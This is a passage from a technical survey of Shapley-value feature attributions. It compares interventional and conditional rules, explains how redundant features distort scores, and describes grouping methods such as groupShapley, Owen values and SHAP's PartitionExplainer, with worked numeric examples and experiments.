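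The conditional rule gives all three functions the same scores because it averages only over cases in which B and C agree. For example, if A and B are independent and each equals 1 in one per cent of cases, the scores for (1, 1, 1) are 0.66 for A and 0.17 each for B and C. If C were not a player, A and B would get 0.50 each. A's score under the conditional rule therefore depends on whether C is a player, whereas its score under the interventional rule depends on which of the three functions training happened to produce.

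Supporters of the interventional rule can reply that the scores differ because the functions differ. Suppose A is the main switch of an alarm, and B and C are two smoke sensors that have always agreed. The function x_A x_B uses only B, x_A x_B x_C requires both sensors to detect smoke, and x_A max(x_B, x_C) requires at least one. If C fails and reports 0 during a fire, the alarm stays silent under x_A x_B x_C but sounds under the other two functions. An engineer would want to know which function the alarm uses, but could not determine this from past data.

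The objection is that the functions differ only on inputs that never occur. If B and C come from the same database entry, the case (1, 1, 0) will never arise. Training did not constrain the model's output for such cases, so its behaviour there is largely an accident. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs X₁ and X₂ and a third input X₃ that is their product. To explain a prediction, the interventional rule has to combine the known X₁ and X₂ with values of X₃ that are not their product. Such inputs were not in the training data, but the model's outputs for them affect the explanation.

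Someone can also exploit KernelSHAP's use of artificial combinations of feature values. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on these combinations, so the explanations make the models look fair.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* acknowledges that some feature combinations are impossible, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but treats this as a practical problem. It attributes the problem to sparse data or models that extrapolate poorly, and says analysts can often reduce it. That is plausible for moderately correlated features, since a larger sample would contain more of the rare combinations. A larger sample does not help with exact copies, because they never differ in any sample.

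Much therefore depends on whether the inputs could become inconsistent with each other when the model is in use. This can happen with two sensors, or with two form fields that different people fill in. Two columns that a program computes from the same number will stay consistent unless the program has a fault.

### Weights that the data cannot determine

In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the mean, even when features are correlated. The way the model splits weight between B and its copy C therefore affects their scores but not A's. If B and C are each one unit above their mean and their weights add up to 6, their scores equal their weights and also add up to 6. Weights of 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 10 and −4 all give the same predictions because B and C are always equal, but C's score is 3, 0 or −4 respectively.

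The conditional rule gives 3 to each copy in all of these models. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* has the general formula for two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. With weights w_B and w_C, it is

φ(B) = w_B x_B + (r/2)(w_C x_B − w_B x_C)

If r = 1 and both features have the value x, this formula becomes (w_B + w_C)x/2, which depends on the weights only through their sum. If the model doesn't use B (w_B = 0), B's score is r w_C x_B/2, so a correlation of 0.5 gives B a quarter of w_C x_B.

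If the data determine only the sum of the weights, the split usually depends on the penalty that the training method places on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 18 for weights of 3 and 3 but 36 for 6 and 0, so it prefers the equal split. Lasso regression penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 6 either way, so the split can depend on details of the software. The interventional scores for B and C then mostly reflect the choice of training method.

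Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the example to near-copies. X₁ and X₂ each equal a common quantity Z plus a little independent noise, and X₃ is independent of both. Any model of the form

f = (1 + α)X₁ + (1 − α)X₂ + X₃, with α between 0 and 1,

makes almost the same predictions as any other. With α = 0, the interventional rule gives X₁ and X₂ their own values as scores. With α = 1, it gives X₁ twice its value and X₂ nothing. As the noise shrinks, the models' predictions become identical but the gap between their interventional scores remains. The conditional scores converge to the same values for every α.

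Near-copies with opposite weights can produce even larger differences. In another of their examples, the model multiplies the difference between two near-copies by a large number. If the model is 10(X₁ − X₂) and the noise in each copy has a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14. The interventional scores are 10X₁ and −10X₂, and each has a standard deviation of about 10. A typical explanation would show two large scores that almost cancel out, for a prediction close to the average.

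As these examples illustrate, models that make similar predictions in general have similar conditional Shapley values. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions on the data. The squared differences between the models' conditional Shapley values, summed over features and averaged over cases, cannot exceed this distance.

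Interventional values need not have such a limit when features depend on one another. Replacing absent features with background data creates new combinations, and two models can agree on all real cases but differ on the new ones. The same predictions can then have more than one interventional explanation. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if X₁ and X₂ both fall in certain ranges and 0 otherwise, but no real case has both in range, so the model predicts 0 for every real case. If each range separately contains 20 per cent of the cases, someone whose X₁ is in range gets a score of 0.1 for X₁ and −0.1 for X₂. A model that outputs 0 everywhere would give a score of 0 for both.

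Interventional scores can differ by any multiple of the difference in predictions if a further condition holds. Roughly, some combinations of feature values must be far more common among the artificial cases than among the real ones, with no upper limit on the ratio. This instability cannot arise if the features are independent, because the artificial cases then follow the same distribution as the real ones.

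The result matters in practice because organisations retrain their models. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work at a financial company, mention the US rule that lenders must notify applicants of a refusal and explain which features contributed to it. If retraining moves weight from one copy of a feature to the other, an applicant with the same data and the same predicted risk could get a different explanation. A supporter of the interventional rule would say this is correct because the lender now uses a different column, but the applicant, whose circumstances have not changed, may find the explanation less helpful.

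The theorem describes the worst case over a very wide class of functions, but not how often bad cases occur. A training method that reliably splits weight evenly among copies of a feature may give stable interventional scores. But that stability would come from the training method, so an analyst who has only the finished model cannot assume it.

### Matching the rule to the question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right rule depends on what the scores are for. It recommends interventional scores, which are "true to the model", for people who want to know how a particular model works, and conditional scores, which are "true to the data", for people who use a model to learn about the world. The paper supports each recommendation with an experiment.

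The first experiment uses loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is close to true by definition, because the model is linear on the log-odds scale, where a feature's interventional score is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing related ones, which real borrowers often can't do.

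The other experiment is about finding genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. The researchers used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff. A Lasso model may skip a gene that matters and use a correlated one instead, but conditional scores share credit between the two, so the skipped gene can still rank high.

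But the researchers found that they could also share credit during training. Elastic Net, which adds ridge regression's squared penalty to the Lasso penalty, spreads weight over correlated genes. Its interventional scores found about as many true genes as the Lasso model's conditional scores. The Elastic Net approach took only seconds, while estimating the quantities for the conditional scores took six hours. The experiment is therefore good evidence for sharing credit among correlated features when the aim is discovery, but weaker evidence for using the conditional rule to do so.

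Work from 2026 has not produced a consensus on whether to use interventional or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. It recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* considers only conditional values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses both in its equal-treatment audit on four prediction tasks from US census data.

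Using both conditional and interventional scores helps when the features include a proxy. In the earlier table, B's conditional score is 10 whether the model uses B or only C, which indicates that the predictions follow B's information. B's interventional score is 20 when the model uses B and 0 when it uses only C, which indicates whether the model uses the column itself. The size of the conditional score still depends on how many proxies the auditor has listed.

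*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that weights the model's output by the probability of the input, so impossible combinations of feature values get zero weight. A feature is guaranteed zero credit only if it affects neither the model's output nor that probability, so a copy that the model doesn't use can still get credit.

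This rule gives all three functions of A, B and C the same scores, but A's share still depends on whether the copy, C, is a player. If it is, any coalition that contains only one of B and C produces an impossible input and has value zero, so only the full set has any value, and each player gets a third of it. If C is not a player, A and B get half each.

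## Treating related features as one player

An exact copy of a feature changes Shapley scores because it counts as a separate player. An analyst can prevent this by putting B and its copy C into one group before computing the scores, so that they always enter or stay out together. In the game (10, 10, 30), A and the pair then get 15 each, the same scores A and B had before the copy was added.

There are also practical reasons to group features. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) computes Shapley values for groups because a model with hundreds of columns has too many coalitions to evaluate and too many scores to read, and because correlated columns share credit until most of the scores are tiny.

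### The quotient game

The starting point is a partition, which puts every feature into exactly one group. Each group becomes a player in a new game, the quotient game. A set of groups is worth whatever the original value function v assigns to all the features in those groups, and v can follow either the conditional or the interventional rule. Jullum and colleagues use the name groupShapley for the Shapley values of this game. With G groups, the score of group g is

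φ(g) = Σ [ |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T ∪ g) − v(T) ], summed over all sets T of other groups

Here |T| counts the groups in T, not the features.

Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, work through a case with five features in the groups {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The score of feature 1 is

(1/3) v(1) + (1/6) [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)] + (1/6) [v(1,4,5) − v(4,5)] + (1/3) [v(1,2,3,4,5) − v(2,3,4,5)]

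These are the usual weights for three players. The calculation uses only eight of the 32 possible coalitions because it excludes those that would split a group, such as {1, 2}.

Kwon and colleagues trace the formula to a generalized value that the economist Faruk Gul defined in 1989. Their players are groups of parameters in an economic model, and they use the scores to explain why the model gives different results with Chinese and American parameters. They also carry over the uniqueness theorem, but as with single features, it doesn't determine which set of players to use.

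Grouping features greatly reduces computation. The Shapley formula has 2^(M−1) terms for one feature among M and 2^(G−1) for one group among G. Sorting 50 features into five groups therefore cuts the number of terms per score from about 563 trillion to 16. Under the conditional rule, the user still has to estimate each v(T) from data.

The R package shapr can compute explanations for groups of features, according to Jullum's workshop slides, *shapr* (2026). It concentrates on conditional Shapley values, whereas almost all the other packages that Jullum, Olsen and colleagues review in *shapr* (2025) compute only interventional ones. Python users can access shapr's core functions through a wrapper called shaprpy.

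### Adding up the scores afterwards

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* suggested adding up the individual feature scores within each group instead of using the quotient game. This post-grouped sum generally differs from the group's score in the quotient game.

Take the earlier product of two independent features with mean zero, A and B, in a data set that contains B twice. Under the conditional rule, the two B columns get a sixth of the prediction each, so their post-grouped sum is 1/3. As one player, they get 1/2. With nine B columns the sum falls to 1/10, but the group still gets 1/2. In general, k copies of B get b + I/(k + 1) as a sum and b + I/2 as a group, so the difference between the two methods is

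I(k − 1) / (2(k + 1))

Near-copies produce a smaller difference of the same kind. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the model x_A x_B and a third feature C, which depends on B but isn't used by the model. If B and C are standard normal with correlation q, and all three features equal 1, then by their formula the conditional Shapley values of B and C sum to 1/2 − q/6, which is 0.35 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1/3 for an exact copy. The interventional values sum to 1/2 for any q, because C is a null player in the interventional game.

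But interventional sums depend on how the model combines the copies. The previous section compared three functions that agree on all real data: x_A x_B, x_A x_B x_C and x_A max(x_B, x_C). The interventional scores of B and C add up to 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. If B and C are one player, their joint score is 1/2 for all three functions. This is because both columns always take their values from the same case, either the one being explained or a background case, so the calculation never uses an input in which they disagree.

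Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the post-grouped sum, because it takes longer to compute and is not always a Shapley value of the game among groups.

### When the two totals agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's post-grouped sum equals its groupShapley value if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent of each other. Features within a group can be correlated or interact in any way.

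The proof works because, under these conditions, what a feature adds depends only on which members of its own group are already present, so the large game splits into one small game per group. By efficiency, the scores in each small game add up to that group's part of the prediction minus the average of that part. The group as a single player adds that same amount, whichever groups have joined before it.

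If the model is not a sum over groups, a group's contribution can depend on which other groups are present. For example, when the model is the product of A and B, the two methods give the B columns totals of 1/2 and 1/3, even though A is independent of them. If the groups are dependent, knowing one group changes the expected contribution of another. In the earlier example of f = x_A + x_B with a correlation of 0.5, adding one copy of B changed the totals to 0.83 for A and 1.17 for B, but grouping B with its copy keeps both at 1.

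The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The earlier example with the model x_A + x_B + 2x_A x_B violates both, but its interaction is zero, so the two methods agree. The methods also agree when every group consists of the same number of exact copies.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely meet the conditions, and they ran simulations to see how much this matters. They drew ten normally distributed features with variance 1 and set the correlation between every pair to the same value, either 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. One partition had groups of four, four and two features, and the other had five pairs. For each of 100 test cases, they took the absolute difference between a group's two totals and averaged it over the groups.

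The researchers used six models. Three were linear: one with no interactions, one with products of features from the same group, and one with products of features from different groups. The other three had the same structure but summed cosines of the features and used the interaction ab + ab² + a²b instead of products. They scaled all the models to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

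In the linear models, the difference between the two methods grew with the correlation. Products of features from different groups did not increase it, even though they break the theorem's first condition. This is because the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its features, so when two independent features come from different groups, each group gets half of their interaction with or without grouping.

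If a model multiplies three independent features with mean zero, and two of them belong to the same group, that group gets 2/3 of the product when its members' scores are added up but 1/2 when it is treated as one player. So when a group's members each supply something the others don't, adding up their scores gives the larger group more credit than grouping does. This is the reverse of the earlier product of A and B, where adding up the scores of the copies gave them less than grouping did.

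In the simulations, the cosine model with interactions between groups showed a large difference between the two totals even at zero correlation, and more correlation didn't increase it. This is puzzling because the model's interactions each involve only two features, so the exact totals should be equal at zero correlation. The researchers estimated each conditional average from 1,000 random samples, so sampling error may have caused the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that interactions between groups make the methods' results differ. The effect of correlation is better supported, because it appears in the linear models and the other two cosine models.

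In a further experiment, Jullum and colleagues fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was weak, the differences were small, despite the strong correlation within groups. With three groups, every increase in the correlation between groups made the differences larger, but with five pairs only a strong correlation did. They suggest that larger groups make the sums more variable. Equal group sizes may also matter, since the totals agree when every feature has the same number of copies, and five pairs of near-copies are close to that case.

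The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in charts with a logarithmic scale. As a rough indication, in the linear example with two features and one exact copy, the two methods differ by an average of 0.12 standard deviations of the prediction when the correlation between A and B is 0.9.

### Groups by meaning or data source

The quotient game needs a partition, and one way to choose it is to group features by what they mean or where they come from. For a model that predicts house prices, Jullum and colleagues suggest groups such as the attributes of the house, its location and its past sales.

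One study applies this to car insurance data with 10,302 records and 23 features. A random forest predicts whether a customer will make a claim, and the features are grouped into personal information, track record and the car. Each group's score needs four terms, compared with about 4.2 million for each feature when the features are treated separately. The average predicted probability of a claim is 27 per cent. For a father of two who has ten penalty points and once lost his licence, the track record raises the prediction most. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims, personal information lowers the prediction and the track record raises it. These explanations are plausible and easy to read, but there is no independent answer to check them against.

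The case for grouping is stronger when a model has thousands of inputs. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas use data on 22,283 genes from 127 people, some healthy and some with inflammatory bowel disease. They sort the genes into 50 published gene sets and train a Lasso model to recognise the disease. The model uses 45 genes from 23 of the sets. Even 23 players were too many for an exact calculation, so the researchers sampled 5,000 coalitions. The scores of some gene sets separated healthy people from patients, and a few differed between the two forms of the disease, which the model was not trained to distinguish. The researchers found published studies that support several of these differences, but they note that they are not specialists and did not search the literature exhaustively.

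The same paper explains a bank's predictions of mortgage default from a year of daily account balances. A score for each day would be of little use, so the paper divides the year into quarters and treats each quarter as a player.

Jullum and colleagues prefer to group features by meaning, because a reader can understand a score for "track record", while a group that an algorithm forms from correlated columns may have no obvious name. The method cannot be used if nobody knows what the features mean and their correlations suggest no sensible groups, but the researchers doubt that any explanation would be useful then.

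However, grouping features by meaning can make the problem of copies worse if it puts copies in different groups. In the game (10, 10, 30), suppose C is a copy of B, but the two columns come from different sources and C is grouped with A. The group {A, C} is worth 30 alone and B is worth 10, so B gets 5 and the group gets 25. Without grouping, A would get 16.67, and B and C would get 13.33 between them. In the insurance data, a customer's income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in the car group, though richer people tend to drive more expensive cars. Anyone who groups by meaning should therefore also check for strong dependence between groups.

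### Groups by dependence

Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by how strongly they depend on each other. They measure this with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which can detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses. To compute it for two features, one lays a grid over their scatter plot and calculates the mutual information between rows and columns, which is how much knowing a point's column reduces the uncertainty about its row. One then divides this by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest value any grid can give. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the features are independent. Transformations that preserve a feature's order, such as taking its logarithm, don't change the MIC.

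The clustering uses 1 − MIC as the distance between two features. Each feature starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. The resulting tree records the distance at which each merge took place. Cutting the tree at a chosen distance partitions the features into groups.

In a test with seven artificial features, the MIC groups related features better than correlation does. Three of the features are noisy versions of a fourth feature's square, sine and half. Two others are the coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the last one is unrelated to the rest. At a cutoff of 0.7, the MIC recovers the three intended groups, while ordinary correlation groups only the fourth feature and its halved version.

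Because the method compares features two at a time, it can miss dependence that involves three or more. Let A and B record two independent tosses of a fair coin, and let D be 1 if the results differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of these features determine the third, but every pair is independent, so the MIC is 0 for each pair and the algorithm has no basis for grouping them.

If the groups are independent of each other, the conditional and interventional rules give the same group scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that both rules then produce the same quotient game. A coalition in this game consists of whole groups, so the absent features belong to other groups and are independent of the present ones. Averaging over the absent features given the known values is therefore the same as filling them in from background data.

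Interventional scores for independent groups are therefore as stable as conditional scores, even if one model relies on B and another on its copy. Scoring features individually and then summing the scores within each group does not guarantee this stability, because the interventional and conditional sums can differ when the model multiplies features from different groups.

Grouping also helps with the audit in the previous section. The sensitive feature B and its proxies together get 20 under both rules, whether the model uses B or its proxy C. Listing more proxies doesn't dilute the group's score, as long as the auditor recognises them as proxies and includes them in the group.

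### Experiments on stability

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested how much grouping stabilises interventional scores. They generated an outcome equal to 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise, with X₁ a near-copy of X₂ and X₃ independent of both. They trained two tree-based models, XGBoost and gradient boosting (GBM), on the same 25,000 cases. The models' predictions were typically about 1.4 in magnitude and typically differed by 0.09. XGBoost almost ignored X₁, while GBM relied on it heavily, so the scores of X₁ and X₂ each differed between the models by about 0.18, twice as much as the predictions. When X₁ and X₂ formed one player, the difference fell to 0.05.

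They then trained five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise in X₁ and X₂ and compared each with the true function, 3X₂X₃. The numbers in the table are root-mean-square differences from the true function.

| Noise level in training data | Predictions | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of X₁ and X₂ as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
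| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

All five models predict about equally well. Without noise, X₁ and X₂ determine each other exactly, and the error in their separate scores is about ten times the error in the predictions. More noise leads the training method to favor X₂, so the separate scores improve. The group's score is close to the true one at every noise level. The theory predicts this because the researchers made X₃ independent of the other two features.

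The same researchers also used real data, which are less tidy. They took records of credit card customers and predicted default from 20 features, including credit limits, repayment history and monthly bills. At a cutoff of 0.49, their clustering produced 12 groups. One contained all six monthly bill amounts, three were pairs of repayment columns, and the other eight were single features. The credit limit scored higher than any single bill amount but lower than the six bill amounts as a group.

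One would expect that reversal if the bills share credit for the same information. But a group of six unrelated features could also outrank a single feature just by having more members, so the comparison is not conclusive.

To test stability, the researchers trained a second model of a different type and compared the two at four cutoffs from 0.46 to 0.77. Group scores differed less between the models than single-feature scores did. At the highest cutoff, which left six groups, the total difference in group scores was about the same as the difference in predictions. Grouping had a much smaller effect than in the artificial data, which the researchers attribute to weaker dependence among the features and to the similarity of the two models.

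Stability alone isn't enough to choose the best partition, though. If all the features form one group, that group's score is the prediction minus the average prediction, so two models with similar predictions always have similar scores. The explanation is then stable but contains no information about the features.

### What grouping costs

A group's score does not show which of its members matter. In the example of the moving company that favoured men, an analyst might group sex with lifting ability because the two are correlated. The group then gets the whole 0.10, and the explanation no longer shows the discrimination. Members of a group can also have opposite effects. A driver's long commute may raise the predicted risk while her education lowers it, and the score for the personal information group shows only the net effect.

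Jullum and colleagues consider the loss of detail a strength in most situations, because it keeps explanations simple and directs attention to the bigger picture. When a few features are of special interest, they suggest leaving those features as separate players and grouping the rest. This works well unless the separate features have close substitutes, in which case the analyst has the earlier problem, where B is its own player and its copy is in another group. The analyst can instead keep the groups and then divide each group's score among its members.

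There is also no gold standard for choosing the groups, according to Jullum and colleagues, who recommend explaining the same prediction with several partitions. The choice can change attributions even when no feature is redundant. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features with mean zero and predicts 30. Each feature gets an attribution of 10. If an analyst groups the first two, they get 15 together and the third gets 15, although nothing about it has changed. An organisation that wanted a sensitive feature to look less important would keep the other two separate.

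Critics of the post-grouped sum overlook one of its advantages. With a fixed list of features, the third feature's score stays at 10 however the analyst groups the others, and each group's total is the sum of its features' scores on the chart. In a quotient game, group scores can only be compared within one partition. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that a new partition requires a new calculation, and that the group scores don't help compute the scores of single features.

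Exact copies are easy to group, but near-copies require a cutoff, and any cutoff creates a jump in the scores. Consider again the model x_A x_B, with all features equal to 1 and a third feature C that is correlated with B but not used by the model. Suppose features are grouped when their correlation is at least 0.7. Just below that cutoff, the conditional rule gives A a score of about 0.62. Just above it, B and C become one player and A's score drops to 0.50. Two samples from the same population could have correlations on opposite sides of the cutoff.

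A small change in the cutoff can change the partition. In the credit card data, raising it from 0.46 to 0.49 caused two more merges, and neither value is better justified than the other. An analyst can report scores at several cutoffs, which the clustering tree makes easy, and check whether the main conclusions hold at all of them. If they don't, the explanation depends on the choice of cutoff.

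## Dividing credit between groups and then within them

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced the Owen value in 1977. It divides the prediction among the groups in a partition of the features, then divides each group's share among its members, so every feature gets its own score.

### Joining orders that keep groups together

The Owen value averages a feature's contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively, rather than over all joining orders. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which compares ways of dividing credit among the agents in a multi-agent system, describes it as an average over the orders in which groups join and the orders in which members join within their group.

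In one game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. The conditional rule produces this game for the earlier product of A and B, where C is a copy of B, if the prediction is 1. Without groups, A gets 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each.

| Joining order | Feature that raises the value to 1 | Allowed with {A} and {B, C} | Allowed with {A, C} and {B} |
|---|---|---|---|
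| A, B, C | B | yes | no |
| A, C, B | C | yes | yes |
| B, A, C | A | no | yes |
| B, C, A | A | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | A | no | yes |
| C, B, A | A | yes | no |

With the groups {A} and {B, C}, four orders remain. A completes the coalition in two of them, and B and C each complete it in one, so the scores are 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each copy. A would have the same score if C were not in the data.

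Grouping the players as {A, C} and {B} rules out the two orders in which B comes between A and C. A completes the coalition in three of the four remaining orders and C in one, so the scores are 3/4 for A, 1/4 for C and 0 for B. B scores 0 because A is still missing when B comes first, and A and C have already completed the coalition when B comes last.

This partition is worse than no grouping, since it moves A's score further from 1/2 than the ungrouped 2/3. It also gives B a score of zero, even if the model multiplies A by B and never uses C. An organisation could therefore hide its use of B by grouping B's copy with A.

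The partition {A} and {B, C} is justified because B and C carry the same information. Nothing in the data supports grouping A with C. The arithmetic works equally well for either partition, so getting a result doesn't show that the groups make sense.

### The two-level formula

Let there be m groups, and let feature i belong to a group of s features. R is any set of the other groups, Q contains all the features in those groups, and T is any set of features from i's own group that leaves out i. The Owen value is

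Ow(i) = Σ [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (s − |T| − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ], summed over all R and T

One weight is the Shapley weight for a game among m groups, and the other is the Shapley weight for a game among s members. The formula reduces to the ordinary Shapley value if every feature is its own group, so that s is 1, or if all the features form a single group.

*ShapBPT* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1 can join after any of four sets of other groups (none, {3, 4, 5} alone, {6} alone, or both), and with or without player 2, so its score has eight terms, compared with 32 for the ordinary Shapley value. The four sets have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, and each weight is split equally between the cases with and without player 2.

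### Why a copy leaves the other groups alone

The members of a group together receive exactly the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. In any allowed order, each member receives the increase in value when it joins, so the group's total is the value after all its members have joined minus the value before any of them had. This difference depends only on which groups came earlier, not on the order of members within groups. Since all orders of the groups are equally likely, the average difference is the group's Shapley value.

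In the conditional game, adding a copy C of B to B's group changes no group's total, because the enlarged group adds the same value as before to every combination of other groups. Individual features in the other groups also keep their scores, because B's group is always either completely present or completely absent when they join.

Miroshnikov and colleagues derive the same result in a second way, which also shows how the Owen value divides credit within a group. For each subset of a group's members, they compute the Shapley value the subset would earn if it alone represented the group in a game with the other groups. These values define a new game among the group's members, and a feature's Owen value is its Shapley value in that game. Because the Shapley value is efficient, the members' scores add up to what the full group earns. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*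 (2026) uses this property to explain predictions about networks that change over time, so that the scores for an event's features add up to the event's score.

In the product game with {A, C} and {B}, A alone would earn 1/2 against B. C alone would earn nothing, because neither B nor C has any value without A. A and C together earn 1. Each therefore gets its stand-alone amount plus half of the remaining 1/2, which gives A 3/4 and C 1/4, as before.

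This protection does not extend to features within the group. If a group consists only of B and its copies, k features in all, each gets 1/k of the group's total, so an auditor who looks only at B's score will still see it shrink as copies are added. A copy can also change the scores of other features in the same group. Suppose a group consists of B and D, which play the game (10, 10, 30) whatever the other groups do. If C, a copy of B, joins this group, D's score rises from 15 to 16.67, just as A's did in the ungrouped game. Putting B and C in their own group within the larger one prevents this change.

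### Groups within groups

With nested groups, the allowed orders keep the members of each group together at every level. In the example, B and C must be neighbours, and D must come before or after both. D then gets 15 again, and B and C get 7.5 each.

Nesting can also keep proxies from diluting a sensitive feature's score. In the earlier audit example, B and three perfect proxies shared 20 points under the conditional rule, so B got 5. If the four form a group and the proxies form a subgroup within it, B gets 10 and the proxies share the other 10. Adding more proxies to the subgroup leaves B at 10.

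A tree can represent the nesting, with single features as its leaves and larger groups at the branches above them. Miroshnikov and colleagues define scores for such trees by repeating the two-step calculation at each branch. They prove that each group's score equals the sum of its parts' scores, so a reader can start with a few large groups and then see how credit is divided within the ones of interest. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies this approach to images, dividing credit among regions, then smaller regions, and finally pixels.

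The calculation is simple if every branch splits in two. In a balanced tree of eight features, each feature has three branches above it, and at each branch the neighbouring block is equally likely to come before or after it. The feature's score is therefore a plain average of 2³ = 8 contributions. In general, a balanced tree of n features requires n contributions per feature and n² in all. With 1,024 features that is about a million, while the ordinary Shapley formula has 2¹⁰²³ terms for each feature. The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If features join the tree one at a time, the two lowest have n − 1 neighbouring blocks above them and require 2ⁿ⁻¹ contributions each.

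### The partition explainer in SHAP

The SHAP software offers this method as PartitionExplainer. According to SHAP's documentation, it computes Owen values recursively through a tree of features, and its exact runtime is quadratic when the tree is balanced. The user can supply the tree or a function that builds one for each input. Otherwise the software takes the clustering from the masker, the component that fills in absent features. For tables, SHAP's Partition masker clusters the columns by correlation unless the user chooses otherwise. It fills in absent values from up to 100 background rows, following the interventional rule.

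According to the documentation, the total credit of a tightly dependent group does not depend on how the model behaves on inputs that break the group's correlations. The previous section showed this for x_A x_B, x_A x_B x_C and x_A max(x_B, x_C). These functions agree on all real data, and B and C as a group get 1/2 under each of them.

The division within the pair still depends on inputs that never occur. For x_A x_B, B gets the pair's entire 1/2 and C gets nothing, while for the other two functions B and C get 1/4 each. Grouping therefore makes the pair's total reliable, but not the separate scores for B and C.

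According to the documentation, the explainer returns the ordinary Shapley values for linear models. This holds under the interventional rule, where each feature in a linear model adds the same amount whenever it joins, so restricting the orders changes nothing. The earlier scores of 10 and −4 for B and its copy would therefore stay the same with a tree. Under the conditional rule, groups can change the scores even in a linear model.

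A tree also groups unrelated features, because the clustering keeps merging until everything is connected. In the earlier product of three independent features, each had a Shapley value of 10. A binary tree must merge two of them first, and the feature left out then gets 15 while the other two get 7.5 each. All the true correlations are zero, so chance variation in the sample determines which two merge. Retraining on new data could therefore double or halve a feature's score even if the model's formula stays the same.

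The scores depend only on the shape of the tree, not on how closely related the merged features are. An analyst can avoid this problem by cutting the tree at some distance and computing the Owen value for the resulting groups, with unrelated features left on their own, but this again requires choosing a cutoff.

Correlation can also miss the redundancy that the groups are supposed to capture. Two columns that number the same regions in different orders carry identical information but may have almost no correlation. The default clustering could then place them on different branches, as in the partition that gave B zero credit.

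A contributor to the project argues on GitHub that the explainer computes the Winter value, which extends the Owen value to nested groups, rather than the stated Owen value. The explainer uses a tree that always splits in two, which cannot represent three groups of equal standing, so it cannot compute the Owen value for a flat partition into three groups. The contributor proposed code that accepts hierarchies with any number of branches. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* demonstrates the resulting CoalitionExplainer on housing data and checks it against the older explainers.

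If users limit the number of model evaluations, the algorithm may stop before it reaches single features and leave credit with a whole cluster, as SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer* explains. According to the notebook, this is acceptable for text and images, where a cluster is a phrase or a patch, but often undesirable for tables. The notebook's preferred method for tables is the permutation explainer, which can follow the same tree without leaving credit on clusters. With unlimited evaluations, the exact, permutation and partition explainers give the same answer.

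### Cost and sampling

For a flat partition, the number of terms in a feature's Owen value grows as 2 raised to the sum of the number of groups and the size of the feature's group. With 50 features in five groups of ten, each feature's Owen value has 8,192 terms, more than a group's score in the quotient game but far fewer than an ungrouped Shapley value.

Grouping features does not always reduce the computation enough. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), from the same research group as Miroshnikov and colleagues, gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups. The quotient game alone has about a billion coalitions, and the Owen value of a feature in a group of seven has about 34 billion terms.

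The paper estimates interventional scores by random sampling instead. Each draw for a feature's Owen value picks a random set of other groups, a random set of other features in the same group, and one row of background data. The algorithm fills in the absent features from that row, runs the model with and without the feature's actual value, and records the difference. The estimate is the average difference over all draws. The weights are correct if the algorithm first picks the size of each set, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size.

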